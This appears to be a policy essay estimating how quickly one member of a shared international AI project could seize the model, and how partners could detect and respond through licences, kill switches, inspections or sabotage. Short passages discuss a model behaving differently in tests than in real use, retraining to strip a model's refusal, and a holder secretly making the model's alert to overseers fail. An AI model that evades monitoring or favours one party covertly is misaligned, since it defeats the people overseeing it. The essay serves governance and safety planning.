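The table converts the findings into shares, assuming that AI does whatever it can do ten times as fast as people. It then shows how the 137 days would change if decisive action sped up by the same amount.

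| Evidence | Speed-up of the whole job | Implied share $f$ | Total breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers starting to use AI (He and colleagues) | 1.12 | 0.12 | 199 days |
| Software releases (Demirer and colleagues) | 1.3 | 0.26 | 176 days |
| Anthropic, including other companies' models (Lorica) | 1.4 | 0.32 | 166 days |
| Developers after about nine months of use (He and colleagues) | 2 | 0.56 | 128 days |
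| Anthropic, highest estimate (Lorica) | 2.9 | 0.73 | 100 days |

None of these studies measured anything like decisive action, which might involve weapons tests or negotiations that AI can hardly speed up. The shared system would also probably be more advanced than the models they studied. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports a study of 207,000 scientific sessions with Claude. The study estimated a gain of about two times in computational fields with today's technology and up to 16 times in future, with laboratory work limiting the gains in biology and chemistry. A 16-fold gain would shorten a 180-day stage to about 11 days, but it is possible only if AI does at least 94 per cent of the work.

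In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already reached the doubling of progress that its safety policy treats as a threshold, and that progress could become much faster within a year if the acceleration compounds. An estimate of $f$ made when the partners signed the agreement could therefore be far too low a few years later.

### When the system does not cooperate

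All these gains assume that the captive system works as well for the holder as it did for the project. If it refused, the holder could fall back on its other models. If those were three times as fast as people at every stage, with the same shares as before, the seizure would take 169 days. That is 25 days longer than the 144 it would take if the captive system took over once it was unlocked and worked ten times as fast as people. But if decisive action needed abilities that only the captive system had, a lasting refusal would stop the seizure.

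Research that Gekker and colleagues cite suggests that retraining can probably remove a refusal cheaply. Errors that nobody notices would be harder to deal with. A retrained system might make mistakes because the holder's engineers damaged it, or because some of its original training survived and made it work less well for a holder that had broken the rules. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a system that performed well in the holder's tests might still perform badly later.

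The holder could check everything, but checking is human work and lowers $f$. If checking reduced the share of decisive action that AI could do from 0.5 to 0.3, that stage would take 131 days instead of 99. Developers already struggle to keep up with reviews. At the company that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer handled about twice as many changes, and more of the human reviews became approvals without comment. The rate at which developers later reversed changes stayed flat, so the lighter review did no obvious damage in that case.

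*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 open-source AI projects. People formally reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI. The typical rate for changes with AI was about eight percentage points lower, though the gap disappeared after an adjustment for how much each person contributed. Among people classed as "fleet operators", presumably because they run many AI agents at once, the rate was below 30 per cent. A holder racing to finish before the partners respond would likewise review little of the system's work. The holder would move quickly if the system was reliable, but might lose weeks if it was not.

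The partners could also train the system to alert them, for example by sending all members a record of any request for help against the system's controls. An alert would be most useful before an open seizure, because it could not get out once the holder had cut the network links. Alerts would also miss some sneak-outs, because a holder that worked only with its other models would leave no trace in the shared one.

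Members might resist such an alert because they would want to use the system for secret work, and an alert that went off too easily would expose that work or start a crisis over a harmless question. Under MacAskill's plan, setting the basic rules for the model's behaviour is a major decision, so the US could not remove an alert from those rules on its own. But the plan would hand the development work to companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and all three are American or have an American parent. If a holder could influence the training, it might arrange for the alert to fail, or for the model to favour the holder in small ways before any seizure. The lock would then protect the partners much less, because the system would already be helping the holder while it ran under the partners' rules. The partners would have to inspect the training itself to rule this out.

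### Partners with comparable AI

The partners can use AI too, and before a seizure they have the advantage of being able to change the controls. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) describes how agents can help find and verify software flaws, judge their severity, decide which to repair first and manage the patches.

AI has already helped cryptographers catch a flaw early. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a new American digital signature standard, according to *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost*. HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as before, which removes much of its appeal. If a holder had found the attack first, after the partners had built HAWK into the licences on their chips, the partners might have learned of it only when forged licences appeared.

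On 30 November, Anthropic published a study of theoretical attacks on post-quantum algorithms, which cryptographers design to withstand quantum computers. The study does not break RSA, and AI companies have backed a move to the newer algorithms, Ferreira (2026) reports in *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*. Yael Tauman Kalai, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says the result will not threaten today's encryption, according to Constantin (2026) in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*.

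Stronger controls can cancel the holder's gain from using AI. If the partners used AI to find and fix enough flaws that people without AI would need 120 days to get past the controls, a holder whose AI did half the work ten times as fast would need 66 days. That is slightly longer than the 60 days in the original example, where neither side used AI.

The holder gains the advantage once it seizes the machines. It can refuse every update, so the partners cannot fix flaws they find later, and nobody can patch a weakness in the chips themselves, such as the one in Intel's memory encryption. The partners' AI is therefore most useful when they are designing the hardware and in regular checks before a crisis.

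The partners also need to keep access to an AI as good as the holder's. If every member had stopped training frontier models, the partners' own models would be as outdated as the holder's other models. However, in MacAskill's plan, the other eight founders could unlock the weights without the US if their sites had a complete encrypted copy and any six shares were enough. Placing complete copies outside the US would make the weights easier to steal, but after a seizure the partners would have the same model as the holder.

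## Whether the partners could notice and respond in time

The partners in a shared AI system can stop a seizure only if they respond before the holder has put the system beyond their reach. Their response time is the time they need to notice the seizure, decide what to do and act. Suppose they would notice within a day, take 30 days to decide and need another 14 to act, a total of 45 days. In the running example, the holder takes decisive action on day 261, or on day 137 if AI speeds up its work. Most of the partners' possible responses stop working long before decisive action, so they may not have the months to spare that these dates seem to allow.

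### The point of no return

After the point of no return, the partners' planned response can no longer undo the seizure. A kill switch and a missile both act on the original data centres, so for these responses the point comes when the holder can read the weights and has copied them elsewhere. Copying is quick because the files are small. At two bytes per weight, a model the size of Llama 3 takes up 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Once the holder has a copy elsewhere, the partners can still destroy many of its chips, but they can't destroy the model.

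The table compares the 45 days with three versions of the running example. In the last one, the holder has secretly done 50 of the 60 days of work on the controls before it sends in soldiers.

| Version | Weights readable | Partners finish responding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | Day 61 | Day 45 | 16 days to spare |
| The holder's other AI models help | Day 34 | Day 45 | 11 days late |
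| Covert preparation | Day 11 | Day 45 | 34 days late |

The partners can respond in time only if the holder has neither help from AI nor a secret head start. Even then, their time to respond runs out 200 days before decisive action. Partners who planned their response around the 261 days might spend three months negotiating, and by then the kill switch would no longer matter.

Other responses remain useful for longer.

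| Response | What the holder loses | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Kill switch or expired licences | The project's chips on its territory | The holder can run the weights on other chips |
| Sabotage or attack | Chips, power and any weights still locked | Copies are in places the partners cannot find or reach |
| Embargo on chips and chipmaking equipment | Future chips | The holder no longer needs foreign suppliers |
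| Partners run the same model themselves | Much of its lead | The lead is too large to close |

In MacAskill's plan, several partners could stop deliveries of chipmaking equipment within days. They could use an embargo or other sanctions to limit what the holder gains or to persuade it to bargain, but not to take the model back.

### Noticing

An open seizure would be hard to miss, because the partners' staff would report the soldiers and the monitoring feeds would stop. One day is a reasonable assumption for detection, perhaps with a few more days to rule out a cable fault.

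In the covert version of the example, 61 days still pass between the start of the secret work and readable weights. The partners need 44 of those days to decide and act, so they must discover the work within 17 days of its start. A holder that knew the inspection dates would begin right after a visit, so monthly inspections would always come too late. Fortnightly ones would be just in time, provided they never missed anything.

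In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, the companion to their technical study of chip locks, Aarne and Petrie (2025) list several ways to detect tampering. Inspectors could examine randomly chosen chips, and tamper-resistant cameras could film the machines without revealing what they compute. Chips could also log every time they lose power, and the owner would have to explain the gaps.

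Random checks are more likely to find tampering when more chips have been doctored. If the holder doctored 1,000 chips, checking one chip in a thousand would find at least one of them 63 per cent of the time. But a holder that only wants the weights needs to doctor far fewer, since 300 attempts to extract a key were almost certain to succeed in the earlier example. The same inspection would catch those 300 only 26 per cent of the time, although checking one chip in a hundred would raise this to 95 per cent. If the holder had a method that worked on the first chip, even checking one in a hundred would miss it 99 times out of 100.

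The holder might also pass off ruined chips as ordinary failures, so Aarne and Petrie propose sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction.

Some evidence would come from outside the data centre. Intelligence agencies could watch for AI researchers whose habits suddenly change, or look for unexplained buildings in satellite images. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends interviews and whistleblower programmes, which have strong precedents and can be used to check many kinds of claim.

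None of this is likely to expose a holder that studies the design of the locks on chips it bought for itself. Aarne and Petrie worry that one state might secretly find a flaw that lets it quickly compromise a very large number of chips. If changing the rules required every major state's signature, that state could also block any change and remain the only one not bound by them. They expect others might then take drastic steps to stop it, and that the mere possibility could make such an agreement unacceptable to many important states. In the running example, such a flaw could cut the 60 days of bypass time to hours, and the partners would be too late however quickly they decided.

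In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes the same problem in agreements between rivals to monitor large training runs. If inspectors find a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model, he writes, monitoring "provides information, not a warning".

### Deciding

Deciding takes up two-thirds of the 45 days. The partners would have to agree whether the evidence was good enough and how much risk to take, and some of them might depend on the holder for their defence. Under MacAskill's plan the US could also block any formal vote against itself, so the others would have to act outside the project's rules.

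Better instruments would not remove the disagreement. Daley cites the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not seismologists' findings. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

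The partners could have most of this argument before a crisis. Daley recommends agreeing in advance on what counts as a significant breach and how to respond. He also wants a rapid way to challenge suspicious activity and escalating consequences, such as closer inspection or the loss of market access. If such an agreement cut the time to decide from 30 days to three, the partners could respond in 18 days. They would have 16 days to spare if other models were helping the holder, but would still be a week late if the holder had prepared covertly.

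### Sabotage and attack

The best-known proposal for stopping an AI project by force is "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI before it succeeded, and that rivals who know this have little reason to try. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War, but the threat in MAIM is to disable a project before it can do harm rather than to retaliate after an attack.

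Under the proposal, states would escalate in steps, first spying on a rival and then secretly degrading its training, for instance through insiders or by making its chips fail more often. If that failed, they could openly hack cooling systems or power plants, then strike the data centres and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think strikes would probably be unnecessary, but they point out that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and that building one underground would take three to five times as long. To keep the threat stable, they recommend putting data centres far from cities, allowing inspections and developing joint off-switches.

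States at war already attack data centres. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones took out three belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* describes a strike on Russia's biggest data centre as part of a series that appeared to target the country's AI plans. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) also reports attacks in the Gulf. Because these attacks took place in wartime, they are weak evidence about whether partners would attack a holder with which they were at peace.

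Critics of MAIM doubt that states would recognise when to act. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the red line Hendrycks suggests, a large fleet of AI systems doing fully automated AI research, is so close to a decisive advantage that rivals would have almost no time to respond. A state could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections leave months or years between automated research and superintelligence. They add that a red line need not be exact, since no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid even though nobody knows precisely what response that would bring.

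This dispute matters less for the open seizure of a shared system, because soldiers taking over a jointly run data centre would be an obvious violation. But it still matters just as much for covert preparation, which a holder can do in small steps that look like maintenance.

Doubts about whether sabotage works are more serious for a shared system. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. It also draws on a limited sample of war games, in which sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a state can rebuild its data centres or move the work elsewhere. Delay is useful against a project that is training its model, but a shared model already exists. The partners therefore gain from a delay mainly if it comes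 before the holder has copied the weights.

The threat may also be hard to believe. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the 2018 US nuclear posture review said that the US might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The other eight founders in MacAskill's plan are American allies, and it is hard to imagine any of them bombing a data centre in Virginia. They could threaten a small holder more credibly, but a kill switch and an embargo might be enough in that case. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that states unable to do enough damage through sabotage may see few other ways to secure their survival. It also predicts that any deterrence regime will be temporary, because hardware and algorithms will keep improving.

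Aarne and Petrie suggest a "less explosive" version of MAIM, in which each group of states could disable much of the others' AI compute by refusing to renew the licences that the compute needs to run. They don't expect states to do this often, but the possibility would give states that had fallen behind some bargaining power.

### What each design choice changes

The partners can shorten their response time or move the point of no return when they design the project. The table shows what four measures would do in the running example. Negative numbers mean the response comes too late.

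| Measure | What it changes | Partners' response takes effect | Days to spare: no AI help | Other models help | Covert preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Day 45 | 16 | −11 | −34 |
| Decisions agreed in advance | Deciding takes 3 days, not 30 | Day 18 | 43 | 16 | −7 |
| Remote kill switch, already tested | Acting takes 1 day, not 14 | Day 32 | 29 | 2 | −21 |
| Both of these | Deciding and acting | Day 5 | 56 | 29 | 6 |
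| Licences that last 30 days | No decision needed | Day 30 | 31 | 4 | −19 |
| Licences that last 7 days | No decision needed | Day 7 | 54 | 27 | 4 |

The figures for licences cover the case where the holder tries to seize the system just after a renewal. Licences make delay and disagreement work against the holder, because several governments have to agree to keep the system running, whereas without licences they would have to agree to stop it.

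The length of the licence is crucial. For the similar case of compulsory software updates, Aarne and Petrie use three months as an illustration and suggest that the earliest versions might last one month. A three-month licence would expire too late in every version of the example. The chips also have to wipe the keys to the weights when a licence expires. Otherwise the holder's engineers can keep trying to break the locks after the machines stop.

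A holder that signs the licences and has already got around its own locks could shut down its partners' chips by refusing to sign. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie consider letting a majority, or even a single state, extend the existing permission. Letting a single state do so would not work here, because the holder could extend its own. A quorum of six out of nine, as MacAskill proposes for decrypting the weights, would work better. The other eight founders could then renew one another's licences without the US, and the US could not renew its own alone.

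Dividing the sites between countries does not change the 45 days, but a holder with fewer chips would take longer to train a replacement, so the partners would benefit more from strong locks. The partners would also keep a working half of the project, much as the planners of 1946 wanted a strategic balance between countries with nuclear plants. But a leak from any site that holds the complete weights would make the point of no return come sooner for everyone.

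Partners that keep their own staff, chips and an encrypted copy of the model can still respond after the holder has copied the weights. Unlike a kill switch, this response does not depend on the original sites. The partners have to unlock their copy and start using it before the holder's lead grows too large, which the software estimates in the earlier section suggest could take from a few months to well over a year. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) presents a more resilient AI ecosystem as the main alternative to an all-out race. The paper is about rivalry between states rather than shared projects, but the reasoning carries over, since a holder gains less from a seizure if its partners can carry on without the original sites.

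Separate capacity adds a risk, because each partner that could run the model alone is another possible defector. Shared chip restrictions add another. Aarne and Petrie point out that if every member's chips carry the same restrictions, a state that secretly prepared a way around them can start at once, while honest states first have to find out how to remove them from their own chips. The partners would therefore need a way to release their own chips that the holder could not block.

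### Breakout time as a target

The partners might write a minimum breakout time into their agreement; the negotiators with Iran aimed for one year. They could require, for instance, that the controls keep the holder from seizing the system for at least 60 days.

Such a number may be falsely precise. If the real figure were 40 days, the weights would be readable on day 41 and the 16 days to spare would be gone. The usual remedy is to use ranges. With the earlier range of ten, 60 or 240 days for the controls, partners who need 45 days would be in time in 75 per cent of cases. If AI did half the work on the controls ten times as fast, they would be in time in only 25 per cent. The ranges are as uncertain as the single number, but they show that a modest change in the holder's other models could turn a good chance into a poor one.

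A breakout-time target can also miss covert preparation. If the clock starts with the first visible act, a holder can meet the 60-day requirement on paper while its engineers practise in secret. If the partners assumed, as the IAEA cautiously does, that the holder has already done everything it could hide, many designs would fail the test. It would help the partners to know this before they choose a host.

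More inspection would help too, but it has drawbacks that grow as AI improves. Daley describes a loop in which a country limits access because inspectors, or AI systems analysing their data, could learn its secrets. The limits leave doubts about compliance, which lead others to demand more access. A shared project should suffer less from this inside its own data centres, where members already have a right to know what is happening. That advantage would not extend to the holder's other laboratories, where it would probably prepare a seizure. Daley proposes monitoring that reveals only whether a state is complying, and letting the inspected state check what the inspectors collected. He doubts that this would remove the loop entirely.

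With any fixed minimum, a holder knows how close it may come. Suppose the minimum is 60 days and the controls would hold for 200 at the start. The holder could hire chip engineers, buy more chips and train better models of its own until the controls would hold for just over 60 days, without breaking a rule. Staying there would benefit the holder even if it never seized the system, because the partners would have to treat it carefully, as governments did with Iran for a time. A falling catch-up time causes the same problem in a pause, even when nobody intends it.

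One remedy is to respond to the trend, for example by shortening the licences whenever the estimate falls by a month. Another is to leave the limit vague. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that laws built on loose terms such as "reasonable" still constrain people, while tax law, which avoids such terms, is particularly fragile. A vague limit is harder to exploit, but it makes the partners and the holder more likely to disagree about whether anyone has crossed it.

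The most dangerous effect would be to push the partners to strike early. If they need 45 days and believe that the holder could have the weights in 11, they may feel they have to act on suspicion, because waiting for a seizure would mean losing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how this can become a spiral, in which each side has a reason to attack first because it fears that the other will attack if a breakthrough seems near. A false alarm can start a war, and missing a real breakthrough can give the other side lasting dominance. Such thinking has precedents. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the US seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

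Hendrycks and Khoja answer similar criticism of MAIM by arguing that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, whatever framework states use to think about it. This argument partly applies to breakout time too, because partners without an estimate would still be afraid and might imagine a breakout time shorter than 11 days. But a low estimate can also become an excuse for an attack, as the Arms Control Association has warned about Iran. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. The partners in a shared project could follow that advice by making their fastest response reversible. Unlike an air strike, a mistaken licence suspension can be undone the next day.

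The partners may also not need to be in time in every case. Aarne and Petrie set the value of keeping an agreement at 1 and ask when breaking it pays. If winning is worth $U$, the race that follows ends in catastrophe with probability $d$, and the state that breaks the agreement first wins with probability $P$, it has no reason to do so as long as

$$U(1-d)P < 1$$

With $U = 1.5$ and $d = 0.1$, breaking the agreement is worthwhile only if $P$ is above 74 per cent. If a holder thought the three versions of the running example equally likely and counted freeing the weights in time as winning, its chance of winning would be 67 per cent, so the seizure would not be worthwhile. If $U$ were 2, the threshold would fall to 56 per cent and the seizure would be worthwhile.

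The calculation deters a holder only if the holder is unsure of the outcome. A holder that has finished its preparation knows that it needs ten more days for the controls. If it also knows that the partners need 45 days to respond, it has no reason to fear a kill switch. The partners therefore have a reason to publish what they would do after a seizure but keep secret how quickly they could do it.
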